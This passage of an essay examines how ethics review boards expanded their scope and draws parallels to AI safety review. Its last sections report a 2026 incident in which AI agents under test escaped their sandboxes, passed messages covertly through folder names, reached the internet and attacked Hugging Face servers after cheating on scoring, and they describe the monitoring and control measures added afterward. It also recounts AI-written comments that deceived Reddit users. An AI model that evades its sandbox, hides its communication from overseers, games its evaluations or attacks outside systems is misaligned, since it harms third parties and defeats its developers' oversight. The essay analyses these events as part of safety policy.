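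Consent forms are paperwork too, but the most common complaints about them were that they didn't properly explain the study or its risks, and patients need that information. The letters also went to only 146 institutions, most of them already under suspicion. The official count supports a weaker version of the White Paper's claim, which is that inspectors judged boards by their documents and that many of those documents mattered.

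Accreditation added a private layer of inspection. Since 2001, universities and hospitals have been able to seek accreditation for their whole system of protecting research subjects. Babb found that standards from commercial boards, which mostly review drug-company research, spread to the rest of the field through accreditation, competition and administrators copying one another's best practices. One board's extra precaution could become one that every board had to document. OHRP also considers an institution's accreditation when deciding whom to inspect. Accreditation's own effect is hard to measure, though, because the institutions that seek it are probably already more cautious.

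### Vague terms

When the Surgeon General required local review in 1966, he left universities to decide what counted as a risk, a benefit or informed consent. Later regulations added detail but no clear boundaries. For instance, they define minimal risk by comparison with the risks of daily life, which leaves much open to dispute.

Stark found that boards fill the gaps with "local precedents", informal rules based on their own earlier cases. These keep a board's decisions consistent over time, even if a board at another university decides the opposite. But a cautious decision about one unusual study can also determine how a board treats many ordinary ones.

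Vague terms explain why boards differ better than they explain why boards took on more, because a lenient precedent can last as long as a strict one. The terms were at least as vague in the 1980s, when boards left most social research alone. Northwestern's board, for example, usually exempted it. The penalty for misjudging what the terms covered then rose, and once it was high enough, the safest choice was to read them as broadly as possible.

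The definition of "research" causes a different problem, because a board asks whether a project is research before it asks how risky it is. Harmless interviews can therefore need approval, while something far more dangerous goes unreviewed because nobody calls it research. In the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Guidelines governing human-subject research deterring scholars, expert says*, C. K. Gunsalus, who led the work on the White Paper, gave examples that included doctors trying out new surgical devices and companies putting their employees through severe "team building" exercises.

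### Lawsuits and added duties

Fear of lawsuits helped create the boards. After the cancer-cell injections in Brooklyn, the patients' lawyers argued that the NIH should pay because it had funded one of the doctors. Stark suspects an NIH lawyer had this case in mind when he pressed for stronger safeguards. The 1966 policy moved responsibility from the NIH to the universities, and she argues this was deliberate.

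But lawsuits over the boards' decisions are rare, and the National Research Act doesn't give injured subjects a right to sue. Babb's comparison with equal-opportunity offices also suggests that lawsuits aren't the main pressure. Those offices answer mostly to courts, which reward visible signs of good faith, while review boards answer to inspectors, who want a record of every step. The boards' thick files suit an inspection much better than a trial.

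Boards also took on new duties because they were already in place. The federal medical-privacy rule that took effect in 2003 lets an existing ethics board, or a separate privacy board, approve the use of medical records without patients' permission. Conflicts of interest became a concern after the death in a gene-transfer trial at the University of Pennsylvania, where the lead researcher and the university had a financial interest in a company connected with the work. Federal guidance in 2004 suggested that boards consider such interests.

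Boards came to review scientific merit because the Common Rule has them weigh a study's risks against the knowledge it may produce, and a badly designed study produces no knowledge to justify its risks. That is a good reason to check the design of a risky drug trial, but a much weaker reason to check that of a harmless questionnaire. Some boards also repeat other committees' work. One of Scott Alexander's readers described hospitals where separate committees review a trial's science, safety and statistics before the ethics board reviews them again. Stark met a statistician who had joined his board to "set these people straight". He pushed his colleagues to give advice on research design but not to demand changes to it. He learned a lot about protecting subjects, but still felt that his colleagues had much to learn.

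### Rival explanations

**Historical accident.** Schrag blames much of the expansion on careless wording and on officials who extended medical rules to fields they hadn't studied. Stark, however, had argued in 2007 that federal officials meant to cover social research from the beginning. NIH lawyers thought people had a right not to be studied, even when a study was harmless. When the Surgeon General explicitly included the social sciences in December 1966, he called it a clarification of the existing policy. Both accounts could be partly right, since officials can deliberately include a field without understanding it. Neither account explains why boards used their authority over social research so lightly until the late 1990s.

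One reason is the growth of a compliance profession. Boards used to depend on an unpaid faculty chair with one clerical assistant. In a 2007 survey, more than half of respondents reported at least three full-time staff. *Institutional Review Boards as Academic Bureaucracies* (Zywicki, 2007) analyzes the boards as bureaucracies whose scope grew over time, and *The Costs of Ethics Creep* (2026) stresses their incentive to impose burdens on others.

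The order of events is a problem for this explanation. According to Babb, universities hired most of these professionals in response to the crackdown, so the profession can't have started the expansion. From the mid-2000s, administrators also used software and standard procedures to make review cheaper. Some campaigned for more flexible treatment of social research, which they would have been unlikely to do if they only wanted bigger offices. The profession probably spread and maintained strict practices, but it later helped to loosen some of them.

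Review boards grew partly because there was more research to review. The NIH's budget doubled from $13.6 billion in 1998 to $27.1 billion in 2003, before adjusting for inflation, and medical research was becoming more commercial and more complicated. Part-time volunteers could no longer keep up. Some of the growth was therefore justified, since a university with twice as many drug trials needs more reviewers. But Northwestern's office grew thirteenfold, and a larger caseload can't explain why a board that had usually exempted social research began sending nearly all of it to full meetings. The most likely cause of that change is the threat of suspension.

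### Which causes need a federal regulator

The threat of losing all research exists only where a regulator can suspend it. Official audits also require a regulator, although a company could create the same problem by judging its reviewers on completed forms. Private accreditation doesn't strictly require a law, because large customers can insist on a certificate. Lawsuits require only a court and someone with a claim.

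Unequal blame can add review steps even without pressure from an outside authority. One of Scott Alexander's readers worked at a large technology company that added a new step after every failed launch to prevent that particular failure. Nobody had a reason to remove the old steps, because the time they wasted was spread thinly over everyone. Dozens of people could hold up a simple feature over its wording or the color of a button. Alexander was surprised, since competition ought to punish a company for such delays. He suggested that a dominant company gains little from any one change and can lose a lot if the change goes wrong. This is a single anonymous account, but the incentive it describes is easy to recognize.

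Vague terms and added duties could also cause problems in a private AI company. Its executives can write a policy against "harm" without defining the word, and they can assign any new concern to an existing safety committee.

The main difference between university boards and AI companies is how much reviewers themselves lose from a delay. On a university board they lose very little, but at an AI company their shares, bonus or standing with colleagues may depend on releasing the model. If that raises c, the reviewer's loss from delay in the earlier illustration, from $50 to $5,000, the reviewer acts only when the chance of harm is above 1 in 40. That would be far too lax for a model that could kill thousands of people. The same reviewer might still fuss over an embarrassing answer from a chatbot, because it is likely to happen and easy to fix or blame on someone. An AI safety body could thus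 be too strict about small harms and too lax about catastrophic ones. This prediction comes from a very simple model of reviewers' incentives, and there is little evidence from AI companies.

Another of Alexander's readers described a partial remedy that Google uses for ordinary software. Managers set an "error budget", the number of failures they will accept over a given period. The people responsible must answer for too few failures as well as too many, since too few suggests that the company is releasing changes too slowly. This gives somebody a reason to object to excessive caution, a check that research ethics boards have mostly lacked. The method works because small failures are common enough to count and minor enough to tolerate, so it can't be used for catastrophes.

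## What wider review cost and whether it protected research subjects

Critics of wide ethics review say that it takes time and money, that it delays or prevents useful research, and that harmless studies take reviewers' attention away from dangerous ones. The third claim has the least evidence behind it, but it is the only one strictly about mission creep, since a board that reviewed only drug trials could still be slow and expensive.

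### Time and money

In 2006 Lee Green and colleagues reported how long it took to get approval for a study observing care at 43 clinics of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The study would not have changed anyone's treatment, but it needed a board's agreement for every site. Approvals took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286. Over 19 months, the researchers' staff spent about 4,680 hours on the approvals alone, or about 109 hours per clinic.

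Approval from a single committee is usually faster. In New South Wales, applications spent an average of 77 days in review in 2012, according to Hunter (2015) in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?* Committees had the applications for 45 of those days and researchers had them for the other 32, presumably to make changes the committees wanted, so the committees did not cause all of the delay. Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues (2025), in *Chat-IRB?*, blame delays on understaffed offices and unclear letters from boards, but also on incomplete applications and researchers who are slow to answer questions.

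The total financial cost is harder to estimate. Jeremy Sugarman and colleagues reported in 2005 that the median academic medical center in their survey spent about $742,000 a year on its boards, and the highest-spending center about $4.7 million. Researchers also have their own costs. The few estimates of these vary widely, and the highest reach 15 percent of a research budget.

Silberman and Kahn (2011), in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, reviewed the published evidence and found clear evidence of a burden only for studies run at several sites that each had their own board. They also noted that nobody collects data on such burdens nationally. The burden on multi-site studies has since shrunk, at least on paper, because federal rules since 2020 have generally required a single board for research that the health department funds at more than one US institution.

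### Disagreement between boards

The boards in Green's study also disagreed about how risky it was. One exempted it, ten gave it expedited review, 31 sent it to a full meeting, and one rejected it as too risky. If the exemption was right, the other 42 boards wasted effort on a harmless study, and if the rejection was right, 42 boards were prepared to let a dangerous one go ahead.

An older experiment suggests that some of this disagreement has little to do with risk. In a study published in 1985, the psychologist Stephen Ceci and colleagues sent proposals for research on hiring discrimination to 157 university boards. Some proposals included ethical problems such as deception, and others did not. They also varied in political sensitivity, with some looking for discrimination by race or sex and others by height or weight. Boards were about twice as likely to reject the sensitive proposals,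 even when the plans for treating subjects were the same. The main reason they gave was the findings' possible political impact.

This was well before the federal suspensions, so fear of losing federal money can't explain it. The more likely cause is that "harm" was vague enough to include whatever made a board uncomfortable.

### Research delayed or abandoned

Simon Whitney, a family doctor and lawyer, has made the best-known case that slow review kills people. The main example in his 2023 book, *From Oversight to Overkill*, is ISIS-2, a heart-attack trial from the 1980s. It tested aspirin and streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, on about 17,000 patients. About 13 percent of the patients who received neither drug died within five weeks, compared with 8 percent of those who received both. American hospitals used a more demanding consent process than British ones. The trial's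 organizers argued that the American process slowed recruitment, delayed the result and so caused thousands of deaths.

Whitney and the law professor Carl Schneider later confirmed that estimate. Hunter reports that they put the loss at 6,538 lives, though that figure is misleadingly precise. City Journal's *Unblocking Medical Breakthroughs* gives a range of 3,600 to 10,000 for the same trial.

The basic calculation is simple:

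lives lost = patients treated per month × share of them the treatment saves × months of delay

If 10,000 patients a month would receive a treatment that saves 5 in every 100, each month of delay leads to 500 more deaths. The total depends on how many months were lost, which nobody observed. The estimate relies on the plausible but uncertain assumptions that the consent process caused the slow recruitment, that faster American recruitment would have ended the whole trial earlier, and that doctors would have adopted the drugs correspondingly sooner.

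A more serious problem is that the estimate relies on ISIS-2, one of the most successful trials in medical history. Most trials don't find anything that saves thousands of people. A fair estimate of the harm from delay would average over the failures too, including trials of treatments that turned out to be harmful. The average could still be large, because a few great successes may outweigh many failures, but we can't estimate it from one trial.

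ISIS-2 is also not an example of mission creep. It tested powerful drugs on people in mortal danger, which is the kind of research that boards exist to review. If Whitney is right, the trial shows that consent rules were too burdensome for an emergency, not that boards reviewed too many kinds of work.

The Keystone project is a better example of harmful expansion. Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins and colleagues in Michigan had intensive-care units follow a checklist of ordinary precautions, such as washing hands, when inserting a tube into a large vein. Infections fell by up to two thirds. The Hopkins board had treated the project as exempt, but in 2007 OHRP, the federal oversight office, objected that it needed proper review. OHRP was applying rules meant for experiments to a program that helped doctors take precautions they already knew they should take. The hospitals stopped collecting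 data, and the office relented early the next year. A longer halt could have led to deaths, as Whitney notes, citing an argument by Beauchamp.

Whitney also complains about delays to SUPPORT, a trial that compared two ranges of oxygen level for premature babies. Whitney argues that during those years doctors knew less than they could have about how to save infants from blindness and death. According to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, federal regulators at OHRP objected that the trial's consent form left out foreseeable risks. More oxygen might raise the risk of an eye disorder, and less might raise the risk of death. Both complaints could be correct, since a board can take a long time to review a study and still approve a consent form that omits the most important risks.

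Abandoned studies are the hardest loss to count because no database records them. A surgeon writing under a pseudonym described joining an approved study that needed a 3-millimeter sliver of skin from the edge of a cut the surgeon was already making for an operation. The consent form for the operation was one page long, but the form for the skin sample was six pages, and the surgeon had to read all of it aloud. The first three patients offered to sign but refused to listen, and the surgeon gave up that kind of research after one day. There must be other such cases.

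### Whether harmless studies crowd out dangerous ones

The main official source for the claim about attention is *Institutional Review Boards* (1998), a report by the Office of Inspector General, the internal watchdog of the Department of Health and Human Services. It concluded that boards "review too much, too quickly, with too little expertise". The inspectors gathered information from about 75 boards and visited six large academic medical centers.

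The six centers reported that new reviews had risen by an average of 42 percent in five years, and some now handled more than 2,000 research plans. Their recent meetings typically lasted about two and a half hours and covered an average of 18 new studies, 9 expedited reviews, 43 amendments and 21 reports of patients who had fallen ill or been hurt during a trial. That left less than two minutes per item. Boards coped by having one or two members read each plan in advance, and some hardly discussed a study unless those members raised a concern.

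Checks on studies already under way suffered most. One board approved several of its annual reviews and amendments in the last 15 minutes of a meeting. A member of another board told the inspectors that he read the annual summaries during the meeting to see whether a patient had died, and generally asked no questions if nobody had.

This is good evidence that boards were overloaded, but the inspectors did not blame social science. They listed six changes in the boards' environment, including more commercial research, more trials spread over many hospitals, and new fields such as gene therapy. None of the six involved surveys, interviews or oral history. The AAUP's figures also suggest that social science was not the main cause. If about three quarters of the research before the boards was clinical or biomedical, and every case took equal time, removing all other research would have given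 each remaining study only a third more attention.

The effect could have been larger at some universities. Northwestern began sending nearly all of its social research to full meetings, where it competed directly with medical experiments for time. But Northwestern made this change after the Inspector General's report, so the inspectors can't have seen it in 1998.

Boards also wasted attention on low-value work in dangerous research, where their attention was most needed. They received reports of illness or injury from every hospital in a large trial, usually without the information needed to interpret them. One board was getting about 200 a month. A report that a patient in another state had a seizure means little to a reader who doesn't know how many patients took the drug, even though reading such reports sounds like exactly what a safety board should do.

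The inspectors did not audit any board or investigate particular studies for the report, and they said they were not claiming widespread harm to subjects. Two professional associations complained that some of the wording was alarmist and went further than the methods allowed. Two years after the report, Grob (2000), in *Protecting Human Subjects*, told Congress that the department had taken some promising steps but had carried out few of the recommendations.

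In a study summarized in *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*, Charles Lidz and colleagues later documented 104 reviews by 20 panels at ten large medical institutions. The panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88 percent of cases. But they did not discuss how to reduce the risk in 21 percent of the studies that carried more than minimal risk, and half of all the reviews included no comparison of risks with benefits. A missing discussion isn't always a failure, because a plan may already deal with the problem well. Still, it is odd for a panel to discuss the form that describes a risk without discussing how to reduce that risk.

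Longer consent forms may not inform people better. Lynn Epstein and Louis Lasagna found decades ago that people who read a short form understood the experiment better than people who read a long one, and were more likely to realize that the drug might be dangerous. Whitney's book describes a researcher who had to warn volunteers about HIV and smallpox because a swab would touch their arm after touching another healthy person's skin. A reader who sees several such warnings may well skip the one that matters.

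### Two failures in dangerous research

If review boards miss dangers because they are overloaded, there should be evidence of overload in the cases where they missed them. Two of the best-known failures support this explanation, one much more strongly than the other.

Ellen Roche, the volunteer whose death led to the suspension at Johns Hopkins in 2001, was a technician at the university's asthma center. The researchers had her inhale hexamethonium, a drug that blocks certain nerve signals, to study how healthy lungs keep their airways open. She developed severe lung damage and died about a month later. The consent form did not say that the drug lacked federal approval for use by inhalation. The board had asked for evidence that inhaling it was safe, and accepted a few small published studies. Neither the board nor the researchers found articles from the 1950s that linked the drug to lung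 damage.

Overload probably played some part. Federal investigators found that Hopkins's boards did not individually discuss most new studies at their meetings, and the university later added boards. But the board did identify the right question, and it lacked someone to check the answer in older literature. More time, a pharmacologist or a good librarian might have helped. There is also no sign that interviews or surveys filled the agenda, because these boards served a medical school.

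Eight years later, GAO investigators invented a surgical gel, a company to sell it, and a plan to test it by having surgeons pour it into patients' abdomens after operations. They sent the plan to three commercial boards. Two rejected it, and a reviewer at one of them called it the riskiest thing they had seen there. The third, Coast IRB in Colorado, approved it unanimously. After GAO exposed the approval, Coast agreed to stop taking on new studies regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and it later closed.

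Money is a more likely explanation for Coast's record than workload. Congressional investigators found that Coast had reviewed roughly 350 proposals in five years and rejected almost none, while some of the medical centers in the 1998 report were handling more than 2,000. Companies that wanted a quick approval could choose their board, and a board that rejected a proposal risked losing the customer. The Inspector General had warned about this conflict of interest in 1998, as a separate problem from workload.

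In the same investigation, GAO registered a fictitious review board with the federal health department. Department officials said they did not check whether registrations were factual, lacked the staff to do so, and did not think it worthwhile.

Regulators have also misdirected their own effort. GAO reports that independent boards reviewed 25 percent of research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48 percent in 2021. Yet when the FDA examined its inspections, GAO says, it found that independent boards made up less than 5 percent of the boards it had chosen to inspect. The agency now plans to inspect independent boards at least once every five years. Small cases fairly clearly took attention from large ones here, but the inspectors were responsible, not the review boards.

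### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

A more recent failure involved a study of how well AI could persuade people. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Some comments were written as if by a rape survivor, a trauma counselor, or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, and the people who received them had not agreed to take part in the study.

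An ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024, as one of four studies in a project on using AI to reduce political polarization. According to the university, the committee recognized that this study was exceptionally difficult. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was good and covered most of what later caused the outrage. But the committee could only advise, and the researchers went ahead without following its recommendations.

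The researchers also changed the experiment without consulting the committee, according to the forum's moderators. The moderators reported that the committee had seen a plan for arguments based on people's values. The researchers then switched to arguments tailored to each user's likely age, sex, ethnicity and politics, which a second AI model guessed from the user's earlier posts.

When the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first described the risks as minimal. After the story became public, the researchers agreed not to publish, and the committee promised stricter review in future.

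The committee found the problem but lacked the power to act on it, and it had no way of learning that the plan had changed. Neither limitation resulted from overload. An American board with authority over the study could have refused approval, but it too would have depended on the researchers to report the change. The case is also a reason not to exempt all social research from review. The experiment used only written comments, but it deceived people about rape and race in a place where they had come to argue in good faith. Pattullo's proposal of the late 1970s would have kept it under review because of the deceit.

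### What is known about protection

In 2011 Lura Abbott and Christine Grady reviewed the empirical research on American boards and found 43 studies. Researchers had described who sat on boards, how long reviews took and how much decisions varied, but hardly anyone had tried to measure whether the boards protected people. Nicholls and colleagues (2015) searched more widely for *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* and found much the same. Of their 198 papers, 74 percent assessed administrative processes and about half reported the views of board members. Only seven papers studied the people who take part in research.

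The Illinois White Paper itself complained in 2005 that the data were missing. Its main charge was that trivial reviews weaken protection where it is most needed. That is a claim about effectiveness, and the critics had no better measure of protection than the boards did.

GAO reported in 2023 that neither OHRP nor the FDA had ever assessed whether boards protect research subjects, although official bodies had been urging the government to find a way to do so since the late 1990s. Such an assessment is difficult because nobody has a validated measure, and because a board works alongside sponsors, hospitals and researchers, which makes its own contribution hard to isolate. GAO suggested alternatives, such as having outsiders audit meetings, giving boards mock proposals with ethical problems, and asking research participants whether they feel protected.

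The department agreed to look into ways of measuring review boards' effectiveness. Its advisory committee, SACHRP, made recommendations in October 2023, and a public meeting a year later discussed four possible approaches. GAO then closed its recommendation as implemented, but noted that the department had adopted no new way of measuring effectiveness. The department also told GAO that staff cuts at OHRP were slowing its work on related recommendations, such as deciding how many boards it should inspect.

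Abdirisak's *Evaluating the Quality of Research Ethics Review and Oversight* describes the first systematic analysis of ten existing tools for judging the quality of boards. None has become an accepted measure of how well boards protect research subjects. A consortium that has been working on better measures since 2018 gives a sensible explanation, on its University of Pennsylvania page, for why the literature covers the burdens of review more than the protection it provides. Burdens are easier to document than harms that a board prevented.

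Wider review has had some unexpected benefits. Workers who take paid academic surveys on Amazon's Mechanical Turk have described researchers who refused to pay for completed work, which also damages a worker's rating. Several said the most effective remedy was to write to the researcher's ethics board, or just to mention it. These accounts are anonymous and the sums were tiny, but the workers had nobody else to turn to. The surveys were also the kind of low-risk study that critics want boards to leave alone.

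### Harm that never happened

Defenders of the boards reply that the best reviews leave no visible evidence of their benefit. If a board persuades a researcher to drop a dangerous procedure, nobody is hurt, so nobody writes an article about it. A researcher who expects review may never propose such a procedure. Even Whitney accepts that there is no national record of studies that boards rejected because they would have been abusive.

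The reply that boards prevented harm is reasonable, but it can't show that they work, because defenders could say the same if the boards did nothing. Critics have the same difficulty when they cite trials that researchers never started, since both sides are relying on events that did not occur.

Counting injuries would not show whether review protects research subjects. Suppose that serious harm occurs in 1 study in 1,000 without review, and that review halves that rate. An 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard would require comparing about 47,000 reviewed studies with as many unreviewed ones, and no responsible government would leave that many risky studies unreviewed. When federal agencies revised the Common Rule, they considered requiring researchers to report harms to a central database, but they dropped the idea after commenters doubted that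 such varied reports would support general conclusions.

Two kinds of study would give better evidence of whether review protects subjects. Researchers could send many boards the same realistic proposal with a serious hazard hidden in it, and count how many notice. They could also give independent experts the original and revised versions of real proposals, without saying which is which, and ask which is safer. If the experts usually couldn't tell, or preferred the original, that would weaken the claim that the boards' changes protect subjects.

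Testing the claim about attention requires comparing review performance over time. If the critics are right, a university that stops reviewing most of its surveys and interviews should catch more of the hidden hazards in its medical proposals. If its performance stays the same, reviewing the harmless studies wasted time but did not weaken protection. The wider exemptions of 2018 offered a chance to make this comparison, as would any trial that lets researchers declare their own low-risk work exempt. GAO's surgical gel proposal showed that it is practical to test boards with hidden hazards, but it went to only three boards, and nobody had measured how busy they were.

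## How the scope of AI safety review grows

There is little direct evidence that AI safety committees drift beyond their original mission as IRBs did. Nobody has tracked one over decades, and companies publish their safety frameworks and test results but not their committees' minutes or caseloads, so outsiders can see only changes in the written scope of review. Several such changes have occurred since 2020, some much better justified than others.

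When the scope of review widens, it helps to ask whether the harm in question had become more severe, more likely, or only more visible. Greater severity or likelihood is a good reason to widen review. Greater visibility, perhaps from a lawsuit or a news story, is a weaker reason because attention can grow when the danger hasn't, though it sometimes reveals a danger that was there all along.

### Concept creep in AI safety

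In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" for the gradual broadening of what words about harm mean. A word's meaning can expand vertically, to cover milder cases, or horizontally, to cover new kinds of cases. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a more powerful child. It later came to include one-off or unintended acts, which is vertical creep, and adults shunning a colleague at work, which is horizontal creep.

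*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) argues that the same thing has happened to "safety" in AI. The paper starts from safety engineering, the discipline behind the standards for cars and industrial equipment. That field usually defines a safe system as one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. Harm to health mainly means death, injury or severe psychological damage.

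AI safety review is expanding vertically into emotional wellbeing, as researchers now propose testing whether chatbots make people anxious, lonely or dependent. Fearnley and Habli cite a study in which the "participants" were simulated users, and more than 34.4 percent of them deteriorated mentally after talking to character-based chatbots. Because the users were simulated, the figure is weak evidence of how often real people are harmed. Review is also expanding horizontally into systemic injustice, such as biased hiring software, and existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future.

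Fearnley and Habli don't judge whether the widening is good or bad overall. They think it gives developers a fuller picture of what can go wrong and makes them specify which harms they mean. The widening has also caused disputes. After the UK's 2023 AI summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas said the summit's declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun".

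The evidence is a selection of quotations and doesn't measure how usage changed over time. It also compares engineers with AI researchers, so some of the apparent creep may just reflect the two groups using a word differently.

What counts as mission creep in AI safety depends on the starting point. If we start from safety engineering, catastrophic AI risk is itself an addition. The writers who popularized AI safety in the 2000s worried mainly about machines escaping human control, and by their standard bias and emotional wellbeing are the additions. We can't tell from the history of the word "safety" which starting point is right.

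A review body should probably start with its own founding document. OpenAI deliberately set a high bar for severe harm in its Preparedness Framework so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. By that standard, the framework should clearly cover loss of control over a model but usually not a chatbot's effect on its users' moods, which someone else at the company should probably examine.

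### New harms in frameworks and model reports

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance on ChatGPT and mental-health emergencies other than suicide, such as psychosis, to its standard safety tests for new models. The problem had become more visible two months earlier, when the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued the company.

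The number of people exposed had grown too. OpenAI estimated that in a given week, 0.15 percent of its users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning, or about 1.2 million of its 800 million users at the time. Nobody knows how many of them ChatGPT helped or harmed, but with so many users at risk, OpenAI has good reason to test how ChatGPT responds to them.

OpenAI added these subjects to its ordinary safety tests, not to the Preparedness Framework, so the Safety Advisory Group may not have had any extra work. A longer list of tests is therefore weak evidence of mission creep in a committee, unless the same few people have to discuss all the results.

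In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework. The new capability threshold covers models that could change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations so effectively that severe harm could follow. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework five months earlier. Both companies could read the same published research, so the evidence alone can't explain why they moved in opposite directions. Experiments had shown that chatbots can change people's opinions, but whether this could cause a catastrophe was still largely guesswork.

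Anthropic made a more unusual addition in May 2025, when it assessed the model's own welfare in its report on Claude Opus 4. The company did not claim to know whether Claude has experiences that matter morally. Nobody can yet estimate how severe or likely this kind of harm is, and it has little to do with preventing mass casualties. This makes the assessment a very clear example of horizontal growth. However, the addition was to a report, and there is no sign that it delayed the model's release or took up a committee's time.

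### From release to internal use

The first safety frameworks focused on release. This made sense when models mostly answered questions, because a model could do little harm before the public had access to it. But a model that can write and run code on its developer's own computers could do harm before it is released.

In April 2025 Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that companies could use their most capable models internally with very little outside scrutiny. OpenAI's framework of the same month already covered part of this danger. If a model reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, OpenAI had to have safeguards against misalignment (behavior its developers didn't intend) before using it internally on a large scale. In September Google DeepMind extended its own reviews to some large-scale internal deployments.

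These changes were based on arguments about what more capable models might do, since no serious accident had yet happened inside a company. Until July 2026, a skeptic could reasonably have called those arguments speculative.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI measures its models' hacking ability partly with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters. OpenAI ran these tests in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access, and switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. The agents, copies of a model working on separate tasks, could still fetch software packages from an internal service called Artifactory.

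OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* traces the incident to training runs that spring. On May 8 an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't open, so it tried to hack Artifactory to reach them. Four days later another agent left a note in Artifactory asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By the end of May they had a working message board and had used Artifactory to reach the internet.

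The agents' activity crashed Artifactory on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted the tests. The rebuild wiped the message board, but on July 8 agents made a new one by writing messages in folder names. About 1,200 agents used it and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which drew on six days of work at OpenAI's offices.

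Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had worked out the hidden strings by cheating, but they expected the scoring program to also check how they had obtained them. According to METR's reconstruction, they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scoring. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The scoring program did not check how the strings were obtained, so the attack gained them nothing.

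OpenAI's framework covered these tests only in part. A model at the High threshold needed security controls during development, but its other safeguards were tied to deployment. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and testing it was not a deployment in the usual sense. The framework treated tests as a way to find dangers and made little provision for harm that the tests themselves could cause.

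OpenAI had anticipated the problem in its framework. The cybersecurity section warns that a model able to bypass sandboxes or monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk. The framework also describes "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction. But OpenAI classed this as a subject for further research because it thought the threat was not yet understood well enough to track formally.

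The company also had tools that could have helped. It was already using AI monitors to read its models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, though this estimate has some benefit of hindsight because the company improved the monitors after studying the attack. In a separate test, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software.

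The scope of review was too narrow, but OpenAI also missed or did not act on several warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes. An internal team had noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27 a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and they advised that there was no need to stop it. A wider scope would not have fixed this, because staff had already seen the behavior and let it continue.

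### What OpenAI added after the break-in

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* justified stricter safeguards by citing the break-in and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Astra later reached that threshold.

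OpenAI then required monitoring of all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. According to The Next Web, this takes about 20 percent more computing.

The safety documentation that OpenAI called for in September adds a more demanding kind of review. 卜 describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for a Chinese financial news site. The team responsible for a training run writes a case that the run is safe. Someone from another team then writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the case, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case. Any one of them can veto the run, which is a much stronger power than the Safety Advisory Group's power to recommend. Training also pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. OpenAI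 was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them.

In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described offline environments for training and testing models, which the company had attacked with its strongest models to look for ways out. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next, according to the Japanese report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). For instance, OpenAI tests whether a model tries to get around security restrictions before employees can use it outside the sandbox.

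OpenAI's reasons for stricter control of research, as 日本時事新聞 reports them, are persuasive. A model can be more dangerous before its release than after it, because it hasn't finished its safety training and researchers sometimes run it on a larger scale than any customer would. OpenAI, for example, set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. A model in training also takes too many actions for people to check each one.

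This growth looks justified because both the severity and the probability of harm had risen. Astra's Critical rating was evidence that models could do more damage, and the break-in showed that agents would attack an outside company without being told to. The attack also made the danger much more visible, but the case for wider review would have been just as strong if Hugging Face had never disclosed it.

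There is less evidence that the new checks work, and almost all of it comes from OpenAI, because METR's investigation did not cover the company's remedies. One later incident is mildly encouraging. On September 20 an agent in training found a gap in the network controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot. A monitor detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. In July, OpenAI did not notice the suspicious activity until eight days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems.

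But OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the agent's work. In August it had told staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If this alert was one of the most severe, OpenAI responded far too slowly. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated. It now has a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

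The growth has also reached outside testers. In August the UK's AI Security Institute told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another company had gone beyond the permitted scope of a hacking test. OpenAI responded by calling for clearer rules on how to monitor such tests and when to stop them.

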